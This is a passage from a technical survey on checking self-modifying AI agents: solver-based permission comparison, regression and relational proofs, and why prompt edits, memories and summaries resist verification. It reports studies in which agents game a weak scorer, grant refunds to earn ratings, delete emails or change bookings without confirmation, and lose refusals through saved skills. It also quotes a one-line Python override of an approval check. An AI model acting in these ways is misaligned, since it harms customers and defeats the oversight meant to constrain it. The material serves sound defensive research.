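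| Rate or average: under 1% of replies are late | Probabilistic refinement | Not by any general algorithm; trials can estimate the rate |
| Old constraint, new tool: no customer data leaves the shop | Satisfaction of the constraint after mapping actions to effects | Yes, for finite models, if the map is complete |
| Constraint that depends on the environment: only managers approve | Trace inclusion, plus evidence that the new environment meets the old assumptions | Only for assumptions that someone has written down |

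## Where refinement can be checked: code patches and configurations

Every relation in that table compares two descriptions of behaviour, which someone has to derive from the agent's files. How hard this is depends on the file. A permission file in a restricted policy language has an exact meaning that a solver can use directly. Code also has an exact meaning, but a checker can often work out only part of it. The effect of a prompt depends on the model, and no checker can compute it. A single modification may change all three, since a new tool usually comes with a function, a permission and a sentence in the prompt about when to use it.

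### Comparing permission files

Suppose the shop's payment gateway reads its rules from a file. The old file allows payments of up to $100 to approved payees. A candidate comes with a new file that keeps this rule and adds payments of up to $80 to anyone. Write a for the amount in dollars and L(p) for "payee p is on the approved list". The files then allow these requests:

Old(a, p): a ≤ 100 and L(p)
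New(a, p): (a ≤ 100 and L(p)) or a ≤ 80

The new file adds no permissions if it allows nothing that the old one denied. A checker therefore searches for a request that satisfies

New(a, p) and not Old(a, p).

A request that New allows and Old denies must satisfy a ≤ 80, because the first half of New is identical to Old. Any amount up to 80 is also below 100, so Old can only deny the request because the payee is not on the list. One example is a $50 payment to a payee not on the list. The reverse search, for a request that Old allows and New denies, finds nothing, so New is strictly more permissive than Old. If the added rule had been "up to $80 to approved payees", both searches would have found nothing, and the two files would be equivalent despite their different text.

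An SMT solver automates this search. It takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and other data, and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that none exist. A result of "none" covers every possible request, which no set of test payments could do. If the solver finds values, they give the shop a concrete case, such as a $50 payment to a stranger, which a manager can judge more easily than a changed line in a file.

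### Zelkova and Cedar

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to check its customers' access policies in this way. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Zelkova turns the policy into one formula, which is true of a request if some "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does. Given two policies, Zelkova reports whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. By 2022, AWS was running a billion solver queries a day, according to *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022).

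An example from Backes and colleagues shows why reading a policy's text is not enough. Two policies for a message queue differ only in the prefix `ForAllValues`. The first accepts a message only if its source is `mytopic`. The second requires this only if the request names a source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly marks the second policy as open to the world.

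Zelkova can't always compare two policies. AWS policies can contain wildcards such as `Exam*`, which make the comparison PSPACE-complete. If the solver runs out of time or a policy uses an unsupported feature, Zelkova returns "unknown". Small differences in wording can also change the running time enormously. As a precaution, Amazon's storage service treats a timeout as if the data were public and locks it down, which can shut out legitimate users. When AWS tested a newer version of one solver, it timed out on some queries that the old version had solved, so customers could have lost access without editing anything. AWS eventually ran both versions together. A gate for agents might likewise reject a harmless permission file only because of how the agent phrased it.

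The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for checking access policies. That may be true of short policies that people write by hand, but an agent that searches through many variants of its own permissions is more likely to come across an odd case like the `ForAllValues` prefix.

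AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, so that a solver can always reach an answer. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that its policies have no side effects and no general loops. Their translation into solver formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so the answers are also correct. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the solver as looking for a request and a store of users, groups and resources on which the two policies disagree. Because the search covers possible data as well as possible requests, the result still holds when someone joins or leaves a group.

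Comparing only the file that changed can still give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in one company's account wants to read photos that belong to another account. The policy on the photos grants access to Ace's company without mentioning Ace, and Ace's own policy allows reading the photos. A tool that examined each policy separately and required both to allow the request would report that Ace has no access. AWS lets Ace read the photos, however, because the company can pass its permission on to its own roles. An edit to Ace's policy could therefore open access that such a tool would miss. Barnett and colleagues built a second tool on top of Zelkova that models how permissions pass from one account or role to another. An agent may likewise have permissions in its own settings, at the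 gateway and in a cloud account, and a reliable comparison has to include all of them.

### Solver checks on agents' permissions

AWS now applies Cedar to AI agents. In a service that became generally available in March 2026, a gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool call against Cedar policies before letting it through (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a misleading edit. A shop's policy allows discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition loosens the policy, though it looks like a restriction, and an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports that the old and new policies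 are equivalent for refunds and that the new one is more permissive for discounts.

AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a similar check for ordinary AWS permissions, which tests whether an edited policy grants access that the existing one did not. AWS also describes how to run the check automatically on every pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code repository. If an agent submits its modifications as pull requests, they could go through the same check as a human programmer's.

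*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to apply a rule like Soni's tighten-only rule to permission changes that a language model proposes mid-task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes new permissions. The solver classifies this update as an expansion, which needs approval. The next update limits the Slack permission to one recipient. Because it only narrows the permissions, it takes effect automatically. If a malicious email then causes the model to request permission to send the inbox to an attacker, the solver detects another expansion and the approver can refuse it.

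On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, only 6% of updates needed approval, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The protection depends on the approver, though. If a developer configures Progent to approve every expansion, the solver's classification provides no protection. A gate of this kind must also treat replacing one permission with another as an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one denied, even though the set of permissions is no larger.

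### When fewer permissions break a duty

Suppose a candidate's new file removes the agent's permission to write to the incident log. A search for newly allowed requests finds nothing, but the agent can no longer fulfil its duty to report every incident. Narrowing permissions is safe only when the constraint is a prohibition, although Shi and colleagues regard it as safe. An attacker who can't trick the agent into gaining a permission might still trick it into giving up its permission to write to the log.

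The shop can prevent this by setting a lower limit as well as an upper one. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, call the two limits floors and ceilings. A floor contains requests that the policy must allow, and the policy must deny everything outside the ceiling:

Floor ⊆ Allowed(new) ⊆ Ceiling.

A solver can check that the agent's new permissions stay within the ceiling, set by its old permissions, and still include the floor, which contains "write to the incident log". Zelkova already performs a floor check for Amazon GuardDuty, a security service that needs certain permissions to work. AWS's pull-request example instead rejects any policy that lets its holder stop or delete the audit log. The shop needs both checks, since an agent that can't stop the log may also be unable to write to it. The floor keeps reporting possible, but whether the agent actually reports depends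 on its code.

Cedar also evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones, so a daily limit requires other code to keep a running total and pass it to the policy. A solver query about single requests is therefore not enough to check permissions that an agent can use up. The shop needs a simulation between the old and new counters, like the one Shivakumar and colleagues check in Lean. That proof assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that outside services would return the same results under both policies.

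### Regression verification

Code is harder to compare because it has loops, memory and calls to other code. Proving a program correct normally starts with a specification of each function, and Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* notes that working out how every function in a commercial-scale program should behave can take far too long. Regression verification, which Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed for C programs in the late 2000s, avoids much of this work by using the old version of the code as the specification. It tries to prove that both versions of a function return the same result for every input.

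Suppose the refund agent reorganises the code that computes a refund:

Old: amount = price(order) − fee(order)
New: f = fee(order); p = price(order); amount = p − f

The patch doesn't change `price` or `fee`, so the method doesn't analyze their code. It replaces them with unknown functions P and F, which are the same in both versions. The solver assumes only that each function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Both versions compute P(order) − F(order), so they agree whatever P and F are. Once the method has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it can also treat that function as a shared unknown when it checks the code that calls it. The effort therefore depends mostly on the size of the patch, not the size of the program.

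For loops, Godlin and Strichman rewrite each loop as a function that calls itself. Take two ways of adding up the prices on a list, each of which returns 0 for an empty list:

Old: total(list) = first + total(rest)
New: total(list) = total(rest) + first

The rule replaces both inner calls with the same unknown value U(rest). Since first + U(rest) = U(rest) + first, the two versions agree on a list whenever they agree on the shorter one, and by induction they always agree. The rule fails if the new version adds two prices at a time. Its inner call then receives a list two items shorter, and the solver cannot relate U of that list to U(rest), so the shop would get no proof even though the totals are always equal.

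A successful proof establishes partial equivalence, meaning that the two versions give the same result on any input where both finish. A patched function that sometimes runs forever could still pass. Godlin and Strichman have a separate rule for showing that both versions finish on the same inputs.

### Relational proofs

Agents usually patch their code to change what it does, so proving that the old and new versions behave identically is often the wrong goal. A relational proof can establish other relations between the two versions, such as "the new version never pays more than the old one". Nick Benton published a logic for such proofs in 2004.

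Suppose the old code refunds the full price of every returned item, and the new code refunds at most $50 per item. The verifier runs both loops side by side, one item at a time, and checks that the new total never exceeds the old total.

1. Before the first item, both totals are 0.
2. Suppose the new total is no larger than the old one, and the next item costs p. The new total grows by p or 50, whichever is smaller, and the old total grows by p. The new total is therefore still no larger.

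If the old code never refunded more than the customer had paid, the new code doesn't either, and proving this required no formula for the correct refund. In 2011, Gilles Barthe, Juan Manuel Crespo and César Kunz showed how to merge two programs into a single "product program" that an ordinary verifier can check.

Someone still has to find the relation that holds after every step and decide which steps of the two programs correspond. If the new code first sorts the items by department, the third item in one loop is no longer the third item in the other, and the proof needs a different argument. Language models can help with this. *Schwarz* (2026) combines a model with a solver and prompts the model to add "ghost" variables to loops over arrays. These variables exist only for the proof and change as the loop advances. A solver can usually handle them more easily than one formula about the whole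 array.

### Translation validation and proof-carrying code

A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, also rewrites programs without a human checking each result. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation as an alternative to proving a whole compiler correct. After each run of the compiler, a separate tool tries to prove that the output refines the input, typically by finding a simulation between them. The compiler can have bugs, as long as the tool catches them when they affect the output. George Necula applied the method to the GNU C compiler in 2000.

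A validator doesn't depend on trusting whoever rewrote the program, so it could check a self-modifying agent's patches as well as a compiler's output. It would suit patches that make code faster without changing its results. But compilers apply a known set of transformations, and validators rely on this to infer which parts of the two programs correspond. An agent may reorganise its code in ways that no validator is designed to handle. Validators can also miss errors in loops. For example, Alive2, a validator for the LLVM compiler, checks only a limited number of repetitions of each loop, and an error may appear only in a later one.

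In proof-carrying code, which Necula developed with Peter Lee in the 1990s, the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier has to prove that the program obeys it. This method doesn't compare versions of the program.

1. A small tool on the recipient's side works through the program and produces a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
2. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
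3. The recipient produces the formula again from the program it received, and checks the proof.

If the supplier changes the program after writing the proof, the formula usually changes too and the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the changed program also obeys the policy. The shop therefore only has to run the formula generator and the checker. Early uses checked properties such as safe memory access. "No payment without approval" would need a more elaborate policy that includes rules about what the payment library does. As in other program proofs, the supplier also has to provide the facts that stay true throughout each loop.

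### Threads, libraries and Python

These methods work best on code that always does the same thing with the same input. If two threads handle payments at once, the result can depend on which one runs first, so even an unchanged program may give different results from one run to the next. A verifier then has to cover the possible orders of events, and the number of these grows very quickly.

A checker can treat a payment library as the same unknown function in both versions, provided that the candidate doesn't upgrade the library and the library's output depends only on its inputs. A function that reads the clock or a database meets the second condition only if the checker counts the time or the stored data as an input.

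Python, like other dynamic languages, makes it difficult even to determine which functions have changed. A running Python program can replace one of its own functions. Suppose a candidate leaves the refund code alone, but adds this line to a file about message formatting:

`payments.approved = lambda *args: True`

From then on, `approved` returns "true" for every request. A tool that compared the text of the refund code and the original `approved` function before and after the change would find no difference. To detect the change, it would have to analyse everything the program loads. AWS cites the difficulty of analysing languages such as Python as one reason for choosing Cedar for agents' permissions.

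Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the whole harness and the code the agent writes to be in a typed language such as Haskell. Haskell code can bypass the type system, but a compiler setting blocks this. A developer with an existing Python harness would have to rewrite it.

AWS has replaced its authorization engine, which decides whether to allow requests to AWS and runs a billion times per second, with a formally verified one. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (a 2025 paper from AWS) describes how engineers spent four years building the new engine, using formal verification so that changes would not accidentally alter its behaviour for existing customers. That much work makes sense for a component that every customer depends on. The shop might justify a smaller effort for its payment gateway, but hardly for a harness that the agent rewrites every night.

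### What a model call does to the comparison

An agent's code also calls a language model. Suppose both versions of the refund agent contain

answer = model(prompt, message)

and the patch changes only what happens afterwards. The checker can treat the model like any other unchanged function. If the prompt and the message are the same, both versions get the same unknown answer, and a proof can compare what they do with it.

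Models usually sample their words at random. A proof can allow for this by treating the random choices as another input and giving both versions of the agent the same ones. If the versions then act the same way for every possible series of random choices, they also take each action with the same probability. The model itself must stay the same, which a team can't guarantee if a provider updates the model without notice.

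This reasoning stops working once the prompt changes. The checker now has two values, model(old prompt, message) and model(new prompt, message), and no constraint relating them, so it must allow for the first being "deny" and the second "pay". It will report this as a possible difference even if the agent has only corrected a spelling mistake. The report means only that the proof has failed, not that the change is harmful.

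| Modification | The model's answers in the two versions | What a checker can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Different code after the call | The same unknown value | Equivalence, or another relation between the versions |
| Reworded prompt | Two unrelated unknown values | Constraints that the code enforces whatever the answer is |
| Different code for shortening the conversation before the call | Two unrelated unknown values, whenever the shortened text differs | Constraints that the code enforces whatever the answer is |
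| Different model | Two unrelated unknown values | Constraints that the code enforces whatever the answer is |

The third row covers many code patches. Memory, retrieval and the assembly of the model's input are ordinary code, but they determine what the model reads, so a patch to any of them can have the same effect on the proof as a new prompt. A patch to code that runs after the model call can also have this effect in a longer conversation, because a different action in the first step leads to a different input in the second.

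When the answers are unrelated, the checker has to assume that the model might return anything, as containment verification and *SEVerA* do from the start. Whether a constraint survives this assumption depends on how the code uses the answer. Consider two lines from the refund agent:

`if answer == "pay" and approved(case): pay(case)`
`if answer == "identity confirmed": propose_refund(case)`

The first line never pays without approval, whatever the model returns, so the constraint holds for any prompt. The second line relies on the model to recognise impostors. If the model can return any answer, the agent can propose a refund to an impostor, and the proof fails. It would have failed for the predecessor too, because the identity rule was never in the code. The shop could add the rule to the code by having it check the identity tool's result directly.

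Permission files can depend on models as well. Policies in AWS's agent service can now use a guardrail, a separate check that scores a request for problems such as violent content. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how the gateway gets the score and passes it to the policy. A solver could still prove that raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets more requests through. But it couldn't prove that the scores are right, and the comparison would no longer hold if the guardrail changed.

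### What self-rewriting agents check today

The self-rewriting agents described so far, such as ELITE and Exo, mostly accept patches on the basis of tests. Wei and colleagues report that another system, Self-Harness, tests its patches repeatedly on the same held-out tasks. HarnessBank screens patches on its training tasks before a separate final test. Reusing tasks this way makes a good result weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues also warn that a component with the right interface may still behave differently or disturb other parts of the harness. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists improving a harness without regressions as an open problem.

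*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system that applies a stricter test to changes in some of its code. HASE accepts changes to prompts, memory and retrieval if they improve a validation score. It can also edit the program that scores its own solutions, which would be an easy way to cheat, so it compares that program's scores with those from an outside evaluator it can't edit and records any disagreements. A patch to the scoring program must resolve more of these disagreements, keep the same interface, and leave a set of other cases working.

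In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square without overlaps. The first scoring program checked neither the overlaps nor the edges of the square, and the model found a "solution" that scored 35.46, while the outside evaluator gave it 0. HASE then accepted a patch that added both checks. The patch tolerated overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, although the task allowed only 10⁻¹², and it passed because no recorded case had an overlap between those values. A later solution exploited the gap, and HASE had to patch the program again. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the recorded cases doesn't guarantee that the scoring program will be right in future. A solver could have caught this mistake before HASE adopted the patch by searching for an overlap that the program accepts and the task forbids, such as 10⁻⁹.

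## Why prompts and natural-language constraints resist the check

A solver could have compared the two overlap tolerances in HASE because both were numbers. But many of a working agent's instructions and rules are prose, which causes two problems, either of which can occur without the other. The first is that nobody can calculate the effect of a modification written as a sentence, such as a new line in the system prompt. The second is that a checker can't check a constraint written as a sentence, such as "obtain explicit confirmation", until someone makes it exact.

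| | Exact constraint: no payment without a recorded approval | Constraint in prose: obtain explicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Change to code | A checker can often prove that the constraint still holds | Someone has to formalise the constraint first |
| Change to a prompt | A proof is possible if code enforces the constraint whatever the model answers | Both problems at once |

### A prompt has no behaviour apart from a model

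The definition of a programming language fixes what a program in that language does. No such definition exists for prompts. If M is the model, s the prompt and x a customer's message, the reply comes from a probability distribution M(s, x), and s alone determines nothing. To limit the effect of replacing s with s′, someone would have to limit

the difference between M(s, x) and M(s′, x), for every message x,

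and nobody has a practical way to do this for a large language model.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting the word "only" from "pay refunds only after approval" removes the prohibition, while a complete rewrite of the greeting may leave payments unaffected. The same text can also have different effects on different models. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven versions of Claude. Functions for authentication and databases mostly stayed stable across versions, but output varied more on tasks with a required format, and one version wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The study ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure could be due to chance as easily as to an unannounced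 update. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that adding a safety reminder to the prompt reduced successful attacks for most models, though the size of the reduction varied by model and type of risk.

A paraphrase test seems more promising. The shop rewords the prompt several ways without changing its meaning and checks that the agent behaves the same each time. Some results are reassuring. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put safety before their operational goals, rewording the goals changed scores by at most about 5 points. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) examined guard models, which screen what an agent does, and found that rewording in English changed their verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond ordinary noise.

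In an 80-run pilot in *Read and Ignore* (2026), however, rewording the prompt changed the rates of behaviour a lot, although each model kept its general pattern. One model probed the boundaries of its environment in about three turns per run under the original prompt and almost never under a rewording. Averages can hide the effects of rewording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a guard model to score refusals for safety from 0 to 1. "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" averaged 0.96, close to the 0.999 of a standard refusal, but for at least one user request the two refusals' scores differed by 0.98.

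A paraphrase test therefore provides evidence only about the rewordings, messages and model it used, and sets no limit on how behaviour might change with others. It also tests the wrong kind of edit, because an agent that improves its prompt usually changes the prompt's meaning. In *ManagerBench*, a simple instruction to prioritise operational goals significantly reduced safety, although paraphrases had not done so in the same models.

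### Memories and skills that weaken refusals

Agents also change their own input by saving notes, strategies and procedures from past work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this kind of decline "misevolution" and measured it in several parts of an agent. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The team then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context, using the same weights in both tests. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

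A second experiment changed the order of the model calls. An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary programming exercises and settled on generating three answers and combining them. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Nothing in the new workflow concerned safety. However, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

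Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten rounds on ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. In the logs from shortly before the collapse, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Because one remembered event was enough to change its behaviour, a gate that inspected the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Ten queries per test are too few to measure a rate precisely.

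Adding another instruction, the obvious repair, only partly worked. When the team told agents to treat memories as references and not as rules, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Harmless experience can have this effect too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents on seven models collect experience from benign tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. Every model carried out more of the harmful tasks than before on all three benchmarks. In one web-browsing test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the team replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories, not the longer prompt, caused the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to memories that show agents getting things done and hardly ever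 declining to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some legitimate requests.

Saved procedures can cause an agent to repeat a specific harm in later sessions. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks an agent for a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and asks it to save the script as the team's standard. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent writes the leaking script again. The study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, deleting everything except the saved skills between tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session of benign tasks. The researchers planted nine malicious tasks in each series, so these figures measure what happens after exposure, not how often exposure happens. Learning raised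 success on benign tasks in 15 of the combinations, so a gate based only on performance would have favoured many of them.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) searched for series of ordinary, non-malicious requests after which an agent that had edited its instructions, memory or skills failed a safety test that an unmodified copy passed. It found such failures for every model and every editable part tested. Because the search targeted failures, the results don't show how common they are.

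### Summaries that lose the rule

The most frequent edit to an agent's input is compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model with a summary. Few people would call this a modification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30.

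In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) repeated this kind of test with seven models and nine rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule while the rule was in view. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. It was zero where the summary had kept the rule and 38% where it had not. The rate rose by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a shop's refund policy, compared with 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing a social security number.

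Chen also tested every pairing of three summariser models with three agent models. As the agent, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Changing only the model that writes the summaries can therefore make a candidate much less safe than its predecessor.

More capable models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models a long programming task with three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about one of the three on average. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. For two of the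 models, task scores hardly depended on how early summarization began, so a performance test probably would not have revealed the loss.

Long-term memory has a similar weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, agents merging their memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. In the shop, "the customer says a manager approved this" could become "a manager approved this". Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

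Editing an agent's prompts and rules doesn't always make it less safe. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's prompt, rules, safety notes and tool policy in response to recorded failures, and keeps revisions only after testing both safety and usefulness. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the score for harmful behaviour on a separate benchmark fell by half. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one component at a time, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and rejects any change that makes safety worse. Whether edits make an agent more or less safe therefore depends largely on what the gate for accepting them measures. Both gates are statistical, though, so they can't rule out a violation.

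### Customers who refuse to confirm

A constraint in a prompt can fail even when nobody edits it, as it did with the airline-booking agent that skipped confirmations when customers hurried it. Sikaroudi tested the agent on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi instructed each simulated customer to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with something like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent could therefore complete every task within the policy by asking twice.

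The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and all the tools available throughout. The Concordat agent had the same policy and a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in either state but could change a booking only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved it to "confirmed", and any other message returned it to "chatting".

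| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 50 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 0 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 26 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 0 | 22 of 50 |

The differences in tasks passed are small enough to be due to chance. The Concordat agent's counts of zero violations follow from the design, because the protocol and the count use the same test for a "yes". The informative result is how often the standard agent broke a rule it had been given. In one conversation, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights told the agent to stop asking, and the agent created a new booking that nobody had requested.

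τ-bench's own score missed most of these violations. It compares the final state of the database with the expected one and checks that the customer received the required information. In the first run with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. A gate that accepted new prompts on this score could select for skipping the question.

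With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule on any of the 50 tasks. If the shop tested a new prompt only on cooperative customers, it could conclude that the rule was secure. The pressure in this experiment was also mild and scripted, and real customers may push in other ways.

### What counts as a yes

The protocol itself depends on a translation. Sikaroudi turned "obtain explicit confirmation" into a test that a computer can run:

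the agent changes a booking ⇒ the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

This rule is exact, and Concordat can enforce it on every turn, but it differs from the rule in the policy. Suppose the agent has just proposed cancelling one of a customer's two flights.

| Customer's reply | Keyword rule | What the airline presumably intended |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, cancel it" | allow | allow |
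| "Go ahead" | block | probably allow |
| "Yes, but not that one" | allow | block |
| "Yes, I'm still here" | allow | block |

Sikaroudi gives the third reply as an example of one the keyword test would wrongly accept, and recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The failures in the table have different causes, and a better keyword list would fix only some of them.

One cause is that the word "explicit" is vague. In one GPT-4.1 task, the customer wrote "go ahead", and Sikaroudi counted the changes that followed as unconfirmed. Counting them as confirmed would reduce the number of tasks with a violation from 13 to 12. Both counts are consistent with the policy, which doesn't settle whether "go ahead" is explicit enough.

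Consent also depends on context. "Yes" is consent only to what the agent has just asked, so a formal rule has to connect the reply to the question and the question to the action. If the refund agent describes a refund of $15, receives a "yes" and then pays $150, the keyword rule is satisfied even though the customer didn't agree to that amount. Intent is even harder to capture in a rule, because the same words may come from a customer who has read the details or from one who just wants the conversation to end.

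People who write rules also leave out exceptions. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer and could reverse the payment within a minute. The rule, taken literally, requires the agent to ask that customer first, and the customer has an incentive not to answer. The shop probably didn't intend this, but a checker can apply only the exceptions someone has listed.

Rules can also conflict. If the shop requires the agent to freeze an account immediately when someone reports a stolen card, and also to get confirmation before changing any account, no action satisfies both rules after such a report. A solver can find this conflict once both rules are in logic, but it can't determine which rule should take priority. An unnoticed conflict can be worse than a blocked agent, because contradictory assumptions imply every statement. A verifier that took both rules as given could "prove" that any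 agent is safe in that situation.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann described a general form of this problem in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, which introduced the term "open texture". Open texture is the possibility that a word which seems precise will become doubtful when something unforeseen happens. It differs from the vagueness of a word such as "heap", which already has doubtful cases that a more precise definition can remove. Waismann imagines a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but suddenly grows to a gigantic size. Nothing in the meaning of "cat" settles whether it is one. People could add a clause about size, but no definition can anticipate every such surprise.

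H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car. Whether it covers an electric toy car is unclear, and reading the rule more carefully won't help. Hart gave two reasons. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When a toy car turns up, someone has to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's pleasure and choose.

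On this view, translating a rule into logic adds to its meaning, because the translation decides unforeseen cases in advance, usually by accident. Self-modification makes such cases more common, because a new ability creates situations that whoever wrote the rule had no reason to consider. If the refund agent learns to take phone calls, someone has to decide whether "mm-hm" is explicit confirmation, and if it learns to serve customers' own AI agents, whether a program can confirm anything.

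Hart also insisted that most applications of a rule are clear. The ban on vehicles clearly applies to cars in the park, and "just do it and stop asking" is clearly not the "yes" that the airline's policy requires. A formal rule can therefore still cover a good deal, though open texture limits how much.

### How accurately models translate policies

Even where a rule's meaning is clear, the translation can be wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the usual errors, which include swapping "and" with "if", losing a negation, confusing "all" with "some", and reversing a condition. For the refund agent, the correct rule is

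payment ⇒ earlier approval.

The reversed version, "approval ⇒ earlier payment", requires the shop to pay before anyone approves, and allows payments that nobody approves. A prover can work with either version. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that models may omit part of a sentence or write a formula that fits only common cases, and that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula.

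In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models translated legal problems into code for the solver Z3. The best model, Claude, produced faulty code in about 25.5% of cases. Most of its faults were mismatched data types, which are easy to notice because the solver rejects them. Other failures were harder to notice. Models overlooked implicit constraints, and some reported results from the solver without having run it.

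Results are better for simple rules about who may access what. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks each formal rule by asking a model whether the original sentence states it. The researchers planted 120 errors in which a rule covered more than its sentence did, such as a whole patient record instead of one field. The check found 109 of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and access rules contain few words as difficult as "explicit".

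Such studies are hard to reduce to one accuracy figure because the field still has no unified formulation of the task, according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). Translation is getting cheaper. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model to turn policy documents into solver formulas at between a fifth and a twentieth of the cost of a frontier model. But small error rates add up over a whole policy. If each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 36%.

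### Splitting a rule

The shop can still check a good deal by dividing each rule into a formal core and a remainder. For "obtain explicit confirmation", the core might be:

1. The agent records the proposed change as data, with the action, the item and the amount.
2. The customer replies after seeing that record.
3. The change that the agent makes is identical to the record.
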